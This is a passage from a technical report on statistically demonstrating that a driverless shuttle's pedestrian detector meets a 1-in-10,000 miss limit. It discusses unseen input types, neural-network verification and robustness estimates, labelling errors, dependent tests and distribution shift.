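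The definition of a type matters more. If the only types are day and night, no image is ever new, but if every distinct image is a type, all 10,000 have appeared once and the estimate is 100%. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) extends the idea to types that have appeared fewer than some chosen number of times. The paper describes 1,533 short stretches of movement, recorded by body-worn motion sensors, first by activity alone, then also by the sensor's tilt, and then by intensity as well. The number of observed types rose from 14 to 44 to 78, and the share of movement in poorly covered types rose with it. Under a still finer description, about 95% of the movement belonged to types with fewer than five examples. For the shuttle, each type should group images on which the detector behaves similarly, but nobody knows how to find such types for a neural network.

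A new-type share of 0.4% is 40 times the shuttle's limit of 1 in 10,000. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* counts every input outside a component's intended scope as a failure, since nobody can test such inputs representatively. In its stop-sign example, with a limit of 0.002 and 0.0005 of inputs out of scope, the tests have to support about 0.0015. Treating the shuttle's new types in the same way would sink the claim before any test. The assessor has to argue instead that the detector copes with most of them:

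$$\text{pfd} = 0.996 \times (\text{miss rate on known types}) + 0.004 \times (\text{miss rate on new types})$$

If the detector never missed anybody in known situations, it could miss up to 1 person in 40 in new ones and still meet the overall limit. With 7.7 misses per 100,000 in known situations, it could miss only about 1 in 170 in new ones. Showing even the 1-in-40 rate with 95% confidence would take 119 encounters with new types of situation, all without a miss. New types make up 0.4% of encounters, so finding 119 would take about 30,000 encounters, as long as the original road test.

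That match is expected, because a random sample of real encounters contains new types at their natural rate. A clean run of 29,956 encounters therefore supports the limit even if nobody has listed the types. A claim based on a catalogue of scenarios isn't protected against unlisted types in this way. Waiting for the catalogue to fill up won't help much either. In some distributions with many rare types, the share still unseen halves only when the number of observations quadruples. Reducing it from 0.4% to 1 in 10,000 would then take 16 million encounters, or about 220 years for one shuttle.

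## Turning robustness checks into a failure probability

A road test checks the shuttle's detector on one image at a time, while a robustness check covers every image that differs only slightly from a given one. A single robustness check can therefore cover more images than any fleet could collect. Zhao and colleagues, in their safety framework for neural networks, and Dong and colleagues both try to use such checks as evidence about the failure probability. The reasoning works for networks with a few inputs but mostly fails for camera images, because nearly all the images a check covers are ones no camera will ever take.

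### What a verifier proves

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs showing ten kinds of object. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels, stored as 3,072 numbers from 0 to 255. A common robustness check is whether a network gives the same answer for every image made by changing each of a photograph's numbers by at most 8. There are roughly 10³⁷⁸⁰ such images for each photograph, so nobody can try them all.

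A verifier is a program that calculates with ranges instead of single values. It starts with the range of values each pixel may take and works out, layer by layer, the range of every later quantity in the network. If the lowest possible score for "pedestrian" is above the highest possible score for "no pedestrian", no image within these pixel ranges can change the answer.

The calculated ranges are often too wide to be conclusive. If a pixel, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, lies between 0.4 and 0.6, subtracting it from itself gives 0, but calculating with the ranges alone gives anything from −0.2 to 0.2. Better verifiers track which quantities depend on the same pixel, and split a region into smaller ones when the result is inconclusive. The problem is NP-hard, so the time needed can grow explosively with network size. For this reason, as *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) explains,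 verifiers for large networks are usually sound but incomplete. Everything they prove is true, but they fail to prove some true statements.

A proof of robustness shows only that a model's answer stays the same. Dong and colleagues give the example of a classifier that answers "dog" to every image, which is perfectly robust but useless. A detector that always reports a clear road is just as robust, but it misses every person on the road. A safety argument needs the stronger property that the answer stays correct, which researchers call astuteness.

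### Worst-case and probabilistic robustness

A verifier answers a yes-or-no question about the worst case: does any image in the region change the answer? Probabilistic robustness is the chance that a randomly altered image still gets the correct answer:

$$R(x) = \Pr_{\delta}\big(f(x+\delta) = y\big)$$

Here x is the original image, δ is a random alteration, f(x + δ) is the network's answer and y is the correct answer. In *PRBench*, a comparison of training methods, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that this measure suits most applications better, because most applications need the risk to stay below some threshold and can tolerate a few bad images.

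The two measures can give very different results for the same network. Dong and colleagues applied both to the region around one CIFAR-10 photograph. A network with ordinary training misclassified 42% of the random alterations. The estimated failure rate was about 2 in 10²² for a network that had undergone adversarial training, in which the developer repeatedly alters the training images to fool the network and trains it on the altered images. The verifier could not prove either network robust.

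A rate of 2 in 10²² is too low to confirm by direct sampling. Dong and colleagues used multilevel splitting, a method closely related to subset simulation. Their figures for the adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, are both almost exactly e⁻⁵⁰. This suggests that the program stopped at a preset limit without finding a failure, in which case the figures are not measurements.

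### From verified regions to a prior

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the step from regions to a failure probability with inputs that lie along a line. Suppose a simple detector receives a single number between 0 and 1, such as the brightness of a spot, and all values are equally likely in use. The developer picks 49 values, and a verifier proves that the answer doesn't change within 0.01 of any of them. If the 49 intervals don't overlap, they cover 0.98 of the line. As long as the answers there are correct, the detector can fail only on the remaining 0.02:

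$$\text{pfd} \le \varepsilon = 1 - \sum_j Op(\text{region}_j)$$

Op(region) is the chance that the next input falls in that region. It equals the length of the interval only because all values are equally likely. If 5% of real inputs fell in the gaps, ε would be 0.05.

Zhao and colleagues name two conditions: the verifier must be sound, and all the inputs in a region must have the same correct label. The network must also be right at the centre of each region, and the assessor must know the operational profile well enough to add up the coverage. Doubt about any of these becomes doubt about the bound. Suppose the assessor has 2% doubt about the verifier, 5% about the labels and 3% about the coverage. In the worst case these doubts never overlap, so the assessor can be at least 90% confident in the bound:

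$$\Pr(\text{pfd} \le \varepsilon) = \theta = 0.9$$

If the verified regions covered all but 1 in 100,000 of the shuttle's encounters, this would be the prior that cuts the road test to about 8,300 demands.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) provides some data on how often verifiers are wrong. It compared 13 tools on 3,373 problems in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 and gave one incorrect result, while another tool gave 94. Some of these errors were invalid counterexamples, which wouldn't make a safety claim too optimistic, but a false proof would. If 1 region in 3,000 had a false proof and the detector failed throughout each of those regions, the failure probability could be about 3 in 10,000 higher than claimed, three times the shuttle's limit.

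The true error rate may also be higher than the competition shows. For most problems nobody knows the answer in advance, so the organisers detect a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. Two sets of problems address this, one with known answers and one with deliberately hidden counterexamples. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, while the network runs on a computer that rounds.

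Coverage is a much bigger obstacle than verifier errors. A detector with one input needs 50 intervals of width 0.02, but one with two inputs needs 2,500 squares, and one with five needs 312.5 million cells. A detector that takes a 32-by-32 colour photograph needs about 10⁵²¹⁹. Most of those cells contain only static, so a developer might verify only the regions around real photographs. But ε would stay close to 1, because two photographs taken a second apart from a moving shuttle will almost always differ by more than 8 levels somewhere, which puts the next image outside every verified region.

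### Dividing the input space into cells

Dong and colleagues replace the yes-or-no proof with an estimated failure rate for each region. They demonstrate the method on an artificial problem posed by Siemens Mobility, in which a network sorts points in a square into two classes.

1. Divide the input space into cells small enough that each should contain only one correct label. Dong and colleagues measured how close points with different labels come to each other, and from this chose cells 0.004 wide, which gave 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells.
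2. Estimate each cell's share of real use with kernel density estimation.
3. Assign each cell a correct label. If it contains labelled points, use their label. If it is empty, let the network classify random points in it and take the majority answer. If it contains points with different labels, count the whole cell as a failure.
4. Estimate the failure rate within the cell by drawing random points and counting the wrong answers.
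5. Multiply each cell's failure rate by its share of use and add up the results:

$$\text{pfd} = \sum_{i=1}^{m} Op_i\,\lambda_i$$

Here Opᵢ is the share of cell i and λᵢ is its failure rate. An upper confidence bound on the total accounts for the uncertainty in each estimate.

Dong and colleagues state seven assumptions behind this calculation, and all of them are doubtful for the shuttle.

| Assumption | Problem for the shuttle |
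|---|---|
| 1. The data reveal how far apart images with different labels are | Further images can only reduce the smallest distance found |
| 2. The data set represents real use | Existing images have their own mix of encounters |
| 3. A cell smaller than that distance has one correct label | A person in dark clothes at night may barely differ from an empty road |
| 4. In every cell, the network does better than random guessing | It may miss nearly everybody in some kinds of encounter |
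| 5. All images within a cell are equally likely | Real images vary with light and movement, which look nothing like random static |
| 6. The estimated shares and failure rates are all independent | Every share comes from the same data |
| 7. If only some cells are tested, the choice of cells causes most of the uncertainty | The estimated profile may be further out |

The first and third assumptions rest on an observation by Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues in 2020. In the image collections they studied, the distance between pictures of different classes, measured as the largest change in any one pixel, was several times the size of the alterations researchers usually test. This distance is large when an object fills the picture and contrasts with its background. It may be close to zero for a pedestrian in a dark coat on an unlit street, and then no cell is small enough to have a single safe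 label.

The rule for empty cells is the weakest part. If the detector misses the pedestrian in every image in an empty cell, the method takes the majority answer, "no pedestrian", as correct and estimates the cell's failure rate as zero. Assumption 4 is supposed to exclude such cells, but with ten classes a network can beat random guessing and still give the wrong majority answer. Dong and colleagues call the assumption strong if the network has regions where it fails badly, and suggest labeling more of the cells by hand. Counting every empty cell as a failure would be safe, but nearly all cells are empty for images.

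The paper's results show signs of this problem. The error rate on a test set drawn from real use estimates the failure probability directly, so it should roughly match the method's estimate. On the Siemens problem, the network got 1.8% of test points wrong, but the method's estimate was 0.489%, with an upper bound of 0.490%. On a second artificial problem, with sparse data, the figures were 8.0% and 0.83%. On a third, with dense data and so fewer empty cells, they were 0.79% and 0.52%. Small test sets could explain part of the difference, but the pattern is what one would expect if the method were counting bad empty cells as good.

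The independence assumption seems to matter less here. Each kernel in the density estimate for the Siemens problem has a width of 0.2, or 50 cells, so an error in one cell's share will also affect its neighbours. If the errors moved together in blocks of 50 by 50 cells, the margin of uncertainty would be about 50 times wider, but the upper bound would rise only from 0.49% to about 0.53%, still far below 1.8%.

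### Digits, photographs and two robots

The space of possible images has too many cells to list, so Dong and colleagues adapted the method. They compressed each image to a few numbers, estimated the profile in that compressed space, rebuilt the images, and tested a region around each image in a random sample.

| Data | Training | Errors on test set | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
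| MNIST | Ordinary | 2.35% | 0.047% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 2.12% | 0.018% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 8.54% | 31.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 16.28% | 9.7% |

Adversarial training reduced the estimated failure probability on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, although it nearly doubled the ordinary test error on CIFAR-10. But the estimates predict errors on new images poorly. For MNIST with ordinary training, the estimate is about 50 times lower than the test error, and for CIFAR-10 it is almost four times higher.

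The high figure for CIFAR-10 comes from the alterations, which change each pixel by up to a tenth of its full range, more noise than most cameras produce. The low figure for MNIST probably comes from the weights. Dong and colleagues select regions from the data set and weight each by how common such images are. If the data set represents real use, common images already appear in it more often, so the weighting counts their frequency twice. Dong and colleagues report that with equal weights, the MNIST estimate is higher than the test error.

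The same mistake would be dangerous for the shuttle. If its three conditions take up equal space in the compressed description, counting common encounters twice would reduce the estimate from 7.7 misses per 100,000 to about 1.2, because encounters with people half hidden at night would get almost no weight.

The two robot studies used YOLOv3, a common object detector. A simulated underwater vehicle had to recognise six objects, such as a pipe and a docking cage, and a real wheeled robot had to recognise five traffic signs. Dong and colleagues measured ordinary performance by mean average precision, which is 1 if the detector finds every object without false alarms. Adversarial training lowered the underwater vehicle's score on test images from 0.917 to 0.854, but it also reduced the vehicle's estimated failure probability.

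The score fell much more for the wheeled robot, from 0.99 to 0.81 on the training images and to 0.80 on the test images. For one-way signs, it fell from 0.99 to 0.52. Dong and colleagues concluded that adversarial training can make a system less reliable if it reduces accuracy too much. Zhang and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they compared 229 networks. Adversarial training usually improved both worst-case and probabilistic robustness, but reduced accuracy on unaltered images. Methods aimed only at probabilistic robustness preserved more accuracy but gave less protection in the worst case.

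The method did better on a hospital tool that predicts the severity of COVID-19 in cancer patients from 11 inputs. Its estimate agreed with one from 100,000 random samples. This agreement supports using the method for systems with few inputs, but it tests only the sampling, because both estimates used the same assumptions about which inputs the tool would receive.

Dong and colleagues summarise their approach as reliability equals generalisability times robustness, but robustness is not a separate factor in their own definition of failure probability. Testing variations of each image can still save effort if failures are spread thinly across many encounters. If every encounter had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a miss because of small changes in light or position, testing 100 realistic variations of each of 300 encounters would produce about three misses. If the detector instead always missed one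 particular kind of person, who made up 1 in 10,000 encounters, the 300 encounters would have only a 3% chance of including such a person, and testing variations would not raise that chance.

### How far the tools had come by 2026

Verification is a growing field. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that 8 teams competed on 25 sets of problems. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 sets. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 problems with no recorded errors, and its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

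The number of inputs, and how much they may vary, matter more for a safety argument than the size of the network.

| Problems in the 2026 competition | Parameters | Inputs | Decided by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control systems, checked over all their permitted states | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 12 of 12 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Image generators with a distance estimator | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
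| Classifying small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |

The control systems come closest to the example with inputs along a line, because the verifier covers the whole space of states. The image generators may make similar coverage possible for pictures. One number sets the distance to a vehicle ahead and four others describe the surroundings, and the verifier checks every image the generator can produce from a range of these five numbers. The proof then depends on whether the generator can produce everything a real camera might record, which is the simulator problem again.

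The limits are still severe for ordinary images. The largest network in the competition had 138 million parameters and 150,528 inputs, but it came with only 18 problems, some of which allowed a single pixel to change. The vision transformers, a newer kind of image network, had at most 76,000 parameters. The object detector took images of 52 by 52 pixels, or 8,112 values, while one of the shuttle's high-definition frames has over six million. Another set of problems allowed an indoor robot's camera to move by about a hundredth of a millimetre, which a shuttle travelling at 5 metres per second covers in two millionths of a second.

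Faster verifiers alone would not close the gap, because the networks that are easiest to verify are not accurate enough. Ladner and colleagues describe six networks trained to make proofs possible. The best classified 83.5% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and for 66% the verifier could prove that changing pixel values by up to 2 levels in 255 would not change the answer. That leaves 34% of images either misclassified or without a proof, compared with the 0.01% of encounters that the shuttle's detector may miss.

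Work on language models covers smaller parts of the system. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives proven bounds for attention, the mechanism that relates words to one another, in the first two layers of GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that treats the model as a black box may have to try every possible text. That is infeasible because the number of texts grows exponentially with their length. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) develops a method for checking robustness across the input space instead of around one image, but the check doesn't measure accuracy, so a classifier that gives every image the same label would pass.

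Probabilistic estimates are easier to scale to large networks because they only require running the network many times. Zhang and colleagues' comparison includes ViT-Large, a vision transformer with about 300 million parameters. But estimating how a large network responds to static doesn't show how often static, or anything like it, occurs on the shuttle's route.

Turning a robustness check into a failure probability has therefore become easier for networks with a few inputs, but hardly any easier for networks that process camera images. If the shuttle had a learned braking controller that took only speed, distance and road gradient, its developer could reasonably try to verify the controller over its whole input range and use the result to support θ. For the pedestrian detector, robustness checks are useful for finding faults and comparing versions, but they are not a good reason to shorten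 the road test.

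## Recognising failures and assuming independence

The count of misses from the shuttle's road test supports the 1 in 10,000 limit only if somebody recognises every miss and the encounters are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.).

### Errors in the ground truth

In an article on language models that draws on older work about software, Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, separates a failure from the judgement that one occurred. The test oracle, meaning whatever procedure makes that judgement, can overlook a failure or record one that never happened. For the shuttle, the oracle is usually a person who watches the recordings and marks where each pedestrian was. The recorded miss rate r then depends on the true miss rate p and on two error rates:

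$$r = p\,(1-\beta) + (1-p)\,\alpha$$

Here α is the chance that the oracle records a correct detection as a miss, and β is the chance that it fails to record a real miss.

Suppose the labels are wrong for 1 encounter in 1,000, and that all these errors turn correct detections into misses. Over the 29,956 encounters of the road test, even a perfect detector would then have about 30 recorded misses, and a detector exactly at the limit would have about 33. The perfect detector would have about 1 chance in 10 trillion of having no recorded misses.

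Labelling errors that hide misses are more dangerous than those that record false ones, because somebody can recheck 33 recorded misses in an afternoon but nobody rechecks nearly 30,000 apparent successes. If the labellers overlook 1 person in 1,000, and the detector misses exactly those people, the test will record no misses even though the true miss rate is ten times the limit. In general, the recorded and true miss rates can differ by as much as the share of wrong labels. A test that records no misses with these labels therefore supports a limit of only about 11 in 10,000, of which 10 come from the labelling errors.

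An assessor who knew the error rate exactly could subtract it, but measuring a rate of 1 in 1,000 to within half the shuttle's limit takes about 1.5 million encounters with trusted labels, far more than the road test.

An error rate of 1 in 1,000 would also be unusually low. In 2021 Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller checked the test sets of ten widely used collections. They confirmed errors in 0.15% of the labels for MNIST's handwritten digits and 0.54% for CIFAR-10's photographs, and estimated an error rate of at least 6% for ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection.

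Labellers sometimes disagree about cases that have no correct answer. The shuttle's claim covers people who are in its path or about to step into it, and two careful labellers may disagree about whether a man standing at the kerb with his phone counts. The written instructions have to settle such cases before the test. Zhao warns that changing the instructions or the labellers can alter the measured reliability of an unchanged system.

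Majority voting helps less when labellers tend to make the same errors. If three labellers each err independently on 1 encounter in 1,000, the majority is wrong about 3 times in a million. Suppose instead that each labeller is wrong on 9% of the hardest 1% of encounters and on about 1 in 10,000 of the rest. Each still errs on 1 in 1,000 overall, but the majority is wrong on about 2.3 in 10,000, more than twice the shuttle's limit. Comparing the labellers with each other can't reveal an error they all make, so Zhao recommends checking them against audited reference cases. For the shuttle, many of these can come from later images, since a pedestrian who is a few dark pixels at 30 metres may be obvious at 5 metres. The laser scanner also provides a separate record.

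### Interventions that remove the evidence

A decision can be judged in hindsight only if events run their course. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor, a program that checks each manoeuvre a driverless car plans and either allows it or intervenes. If the monitor allows the manoeuvre, what happens in the next few seconds usually shows whether that was right. But if it brakes and the car stops safely, the safe stop may not show whether there was any danger.

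The assessor then has to work out what would have happened without the braking. One method is to record simulated drives without the monitor, so that any accident plays out, and replay them with the monitor switched on. For real drives, Matthew Schwall and colleagues at Waymo reconstructed the path that the car would have taken and modelled how other road users might have reacted. The verdict then depends on the model. In an invented log that Salako and Muhammad use as an illustration, the monitor intervenes three times in a row, each time when the car is about 3.1 seconds from reaching an object at the current closing speed. In the reconstruction, only the first two interventions count as necessary.

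The shuttle has the same problem whenever its safety driver brakes before the detector reports a person. If this happens in 1 encounter in 1,000, the road test will have about 30 unresolved outcomes. Leaving them out would make the detector look better than it is, because drivers are most likely to brake first when the detector is late. Counting them all as misses would make almost any detector fail the test. The assessor therefore has to reconstruct each one, and a single wrong verdict can change the test result. Salako and Muhammad assume in their calculations that every verdict is correct.

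### Logs that omit the type of failure

Salako and Muhammad also examine a different gap in the records. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly (a false positive) or by allowing a dangerous manoeuvre (a false negative), and a log may not record which type of failure occurred. They calculate how much this missing detail matters when the claim concerns the total probability of both types.

They use conservative Bayesian inference to analyse their scenario, in which the assessor is 90% confident that the monitor fails on at most 1.09 in 10 billion classifications and wants 95% confidence in a slightly weaker limit. The first limit is an illustrative target, equal to a hundredth of the American road death rate per mile. The assessor also believes that no monitor is perfect, and can express this either as a minimum for the total failure probability or as a separate minimum of 1 in 10¹⁵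 for each type.

The log may or may not include the failure type, and the assessor may state either kind of minimum. The paper has a theorem for each of the four combinations, giving the lowest confidence that the evidence allows. All four give the same answer while the monitor has no failures, because there is no failure type to record, but their answers differ greatly after one failure. The table shows how many more failure-free classifications would restore 95% confidence if the monitor had completed about 900 billion before it failed.

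| Failure type in the log | Minimum the assessor states | Further failure-free classifications |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | For the total | About 10 billion |
| Missing | For each type | About 10 billion |
| Recorded | For each type | About 10 trillion |
| Recorded | For the total | No finite number is enough |

Suppose the failure was a needless intervention. An assessor who has stated a minimum only for the total can't rule out that all of a good monitor's rare failures are of the other type. If they are, this monitor can't be a good one, and no later success can change that. If the assessor has stated a minimum for each type, a good monitor could have made this mistake, though it would have been extremely unlikely, so a long enough run of successes restores confidence. If the log omits the type, the calculation allows for the possibility that the failure was of the type good monitors do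 commit.

A vague log can therefore lead to more confidence than a detailed one. The guarantee of conservative Bayesian inference still holds, because it covers only the evidence and the statistical model that the assessor puts into the calculation.

Salako and Muhammad propose that an assessor with a vague log should work out the worst-case confidence for every possible combination of failure types and use the lowest. For two failures, the combinations are two false positives, two false negatives, or one of each. This is safe because, for any given prior, the confidence from the vague log is a weighted average of the confidences for the separate combinations, and an average can't be lower than its lowest member. But if the assessor has stated a minimum only for the total, the lowest confidence after any failure is zero, so the method is useful only to someone who can defend a minimum for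 each type. Pedestrian detectors have repeatedly made errors on public benchmarks, which supports a minimum above zero but does little to show whether it should be 1 in a billion or 1 in 10¹⁵.

The thousandfold gap in the table also depends on the very long test before the failure. One car making ten classifications a second would need about 2,900 years to complete 900 billion. Suppose instead that the shuttle had such a monitor, with a limit of 1 in 10,000, 90% prior confidence in 1 in 100,000, and a minimum of 1 in a million for each type. The test would take 8,300 classifications without a failure. With one failure, it would take about 47,500 if the log was vague and 59,400 if it was detailed, so at this scale the missing detail matters much less than the failure itself. The case in which no finite number of classifications is enough remains at any scale.

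### Why camera frames are not separate trials

All these totals count each classification as a separate trial. In the invented log, the car classifies what appears to be a single object six times in succession in about half a second, as it approaches from 24.6 to 20.9 metres away. Salako and Muhammad accept that the i.i.d. assumption is at best approximate for such data. Dong and colleagues also build the assumption into their definition of the failure probability, as does *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021), which adds that the definition can be changed for uses such as traffic sign detection.

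The shuttle's camera takes 30 frames a second. If each pedestrian is in view for four seconds, one encounter produces 120 frames, and a tester who counted each frame as a demand would complete the 29,956 demands on the second day, after the shuttle had met only about 250 people. But if the detector misses a woman in a dark coat in one frame, it will probably miss her in the next, because she will have moved only a few centimetres. 250 encounters without a miss support an upper limit of about 1 in 84 on the probability of failure, not 1 in 10,000.

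Survey statisticians have a formula for the loss of information when observations come in groups of m:

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here ρ is the correlation between two observations in the same group. With 120 frames per encounter and a correlation of 0.9, 30,000 frames carry about as much information as 280 independent ones.

Counting encounters instead of frames removes most of this dependence, but encounters on the same day still share the weather and the light. Suppose the detector misses 2% of people in thick fog and none otherwise, and that thick fog comes on 1 day in 200. Its overall failure probability is then 1 in 10,000. If its encounters were independent, it would have a 5% chance of passing the 150-day road test. Its actual chance is 48%, mostly because there may be no foggy day in that time. The test would have to last about 610 days to reduce that chance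 to 5%.

The test has to be four times as long because this detector's misses come about four at a time. The assessor could instead treat each day as one trial, which would allow for any dependence within a day. But after 150 days without a miss, the assessor could claim with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1 day in 50 includes a miss. *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs* (2026) mentions the similar option of assessing a language model over a whole session when earlier tasks can affect later ones.

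### How much the independence assumption matters

According to the 2020 safety framework for neural networks, dependence between demands should have a negligible effect when failures are rare. In a 2020 study of autonomous vehicles, Zhao and colleagues treated every mile as independent and called this an "acceptable approximation" in many practical cases. The foggy detector is a counterexample to the framework's claim, because it fails on only 1 demand in 10,000 and dependence still has a non-negligible effect.

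Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, use a simple model of dependence that Jerome Klotz published in 1973. It adds one number to the failure probability p: the chance λ that a failure follows immediately after another. If λ equals p, successive outcomes are independent. The chance of n demands without a failure is

$$(1-p)\left(1-\frac{(1-\lambda)\,p}{1-p}\right)^{n-1} \approx e^{-n\,p\,(1-\lambda)}$$

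The number of clean demands needed therefore grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − λ), which is also the average length of a run of failures. For the shuttle's limit at 95% confidence, a λ of 0.01 raises the number from about 30,000 to 30,300, a λ of 0.5 doubles it, and a λ of 0.9 raises it to about 300,000. When failures are rare, p has almost no effect on this factor, so the error from assuming independence depends mainly on how long the runs of failures are. Salako and Zhao cite a 1996 study by Chen and Mills, which similarly found that a small positive correlation hardly changes the confidence limits.

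Failures are likely to come in runs. The inputs on which a program fails are often close together, so a system whose surroundings change gradually can enter a region of such inputs and stay there for a while. One failure can also corrupt the program's internal state and cause others.

An assessor can't estimate λ from a clean record, since it contains no failures that another could follow. Salako and Zhao therefore let the assessor state a probability φ that successive outcomes are positively correlated, and find the worst prior consistent with it. That prior puts all of φ on a system just over the limit whose outcomes are perfectly correlated, so that it either fails on every demand or on none. Such a system has a 99.99% chance of a clean record, however long the test. If the assessor has confidence θ in a stricter bound ε, and no belief in negative correlation, the lowest confidence in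 the limit p is approximately

$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta-\varphi)(1-p)^n+\varphi(1-p)}$$

The next table applies this to the shuttle, with 90% prior confidence in 1 in 100,000.

| Clean encounters | No doubt about independence | φ = 1% | φ = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,300 (42 days) | 95.0% | 94.4% | 92.0% |
| 30,000 (150 days) | 99.3% | 97.9% | 92.7% |
| 300,000 (about 4 years) | Almost 100% | 82% | 47% |

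An assessor with 1% doubt can still reach 95% confidence, but needs about 10,100 encounters instead of 8,300. With 5% doubt, the worst-case confidence peaks at about 93%. In both cases, the worst-case confidence eventually falls towards zero, because even a detector that misses only 1 person in 100,000 would probably miss someone in millions of encounters, so a clean record that long is evidence of perfect correlation.

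Even a tiny doubt about whether tests are independent can have a large effect when the assessor wants high confidence. In an example from Salako and Zhao, 100,000 independent tests without a failure support an upper limit of 4.7 in 100,000 on the probability of failure, at 99% confidence. With a 0.35% doubt about independence, the limit rises to 1 in 10, more than 2,000 times as high. The effect is much smaller if the software might have no faults, because a fault-free program would also pass every test, but a learned detector cannot be assumed to have that possibility.

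The model is crude, since each outcome depends only on the one before, whereas fog can last all day. Perfect correlation is also an extreme assumption for a shuttle that has driven through months of varied weather, but *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* points out that a faulty oracle could produce the same pattern. If a software error stops the shuttle's log from ever recording a miss, the record will stay clean however bad the detector is.

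An assessor can easily test for that error by covering the camera lens during some staged encounters and checking that the log records the misses. A genuine miss during the road test would also be evidence against perfect correlation. Salako and Zhao show that confidence can then approach certainty if the assessor's initial doubt about independence was not too strong. This takes many more demands without failure than a failure-free test would need under independence, and even more if the misses were consecutive.

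## Distribution shift after testing

A clean road test supports the limit of 1 in 10,000 only for encounters like those in the test, but the shuttle then runs for years while the streets change. A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of demands in testing and the distribution in use. Some shifts are planned, such as a move to a new route, but many happen without anyone deciding on them or even noticing.

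### Three kinds of shift

Let x be an image and y its correct output. The probability of meeting the two together factors in two ways:

$$\Pr(x,y) = \Pr(x)\,\Pr(y\mid x) = \Pr(y)\,\Pr(x\mid y)$$

Each kind of shift changes one factor and leaves its partner alone.

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example for the shuttle |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the inputs (covariate shift) | How often each image occurs | The correct output for each image | The operator adds evening services, so more encounters happen in the dark |
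| In class frequencies (label shift) | How often each correct output occurs | What members of each class look like | A clinic opens on the loop, and a detector that reports wheelchair users separately meets more of them |
| In the correct output (concept shift) | The correct output for an image | How often each image occurs | The town gives pedestrians priority on one street, so a man waiting at the kerb now counts as about to step out |

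After either of the first two shifts, the old test results are still correct, and the assessor only has to weight them differently. After a concept shift, some of the old labels are wrong. Real changes often mix the three. In winter, for example, images are darker and heavy coats make people look different from those in the test.

### A detector by day and by night

Two conditions are enough to compare the methods for dealing with shift. Suppose the detector misses 1 person in 100,000 by day and 1 in 1,000 at night, and that a share s of encounters happen at night:

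$$\text{pfd} = (1-s)\times 10^{-5} + s\times 10^{-3}$$

With 5% of encounters at night, the failure probability is about 6 in 100,000, which meets the limit. With 20% at night, it is about 21 in 100,000, and the claim is false even though the detector has not changed. The claim fails once the night share exceeds 9.1%. Shorter winter days could be enough to push it above that level, and a 150-day road test from April to August would not have included them.

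### How far the failure probability can move

One way to bound the new failure probability uses the total variation distance D between the old and new profiles, which is 0.15 here because 15% of encounters have moved from day to night. Without knowing where the detector fails, an assessor has to allow for the possibility that it always misses the people in those encounters:

$$\text{pfd}_{\text{new}} \le \text{pfd}_{\text{old}} + D$$

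This gives a limit of slightly over 15%, about 1,500 times the target, so the bound is correct but too loose to be useful. If the assessor also knows the miss rates by day and at night, the category bound used earlier for scenario suites lowers the limit to the true value of 21 in 100,000. But supporting a limit of even 1 in 1,000 on the night miss rate takes 2,995 night encounters without a miss, or about 300 nights at ten encounters a night.

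A density ratio is a better measure for rare failures. It is the number of times more often an image occurs in use than it did in testing. If no image has become more than r times as common, then no group of images has either, including the group on which the detector fails:

$$\text{pfd}_{\text{new}} \le r \times \text{pfd}_{\text{old}}$$

Night encounters have become four times as common, so the bound is 4 × 6, or about 24 in 100,000. The bound is close to the true rate because 84% of the old misses happened at night.

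The ratio of 4 still needs justification. It holds only if the mix of nighttime encounters stays the same as in testing. Suppose the later timetable brings the shuttle past a pub at closing time, and encounters with people leaving the pub rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20. The largest ratio is then 50, and the bound is about 3 in 1,000. For a kind of encounter that never occurred in testing, the ratio is infinite.

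Developers can train a second network to estimate the ratio from unlabelled images, but this estimate has its own error. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) splits the total error of a reweighted test into a generalisation gap, caused by the limited test sample, and a ratio bias, caused by using the wrong weights. More test images do not remove the bias. If the true night share is 25% and the assessor weights for 20%, the reweighted estimate will be too low by about 5 in 100,000, which is half the shuttle's limit.

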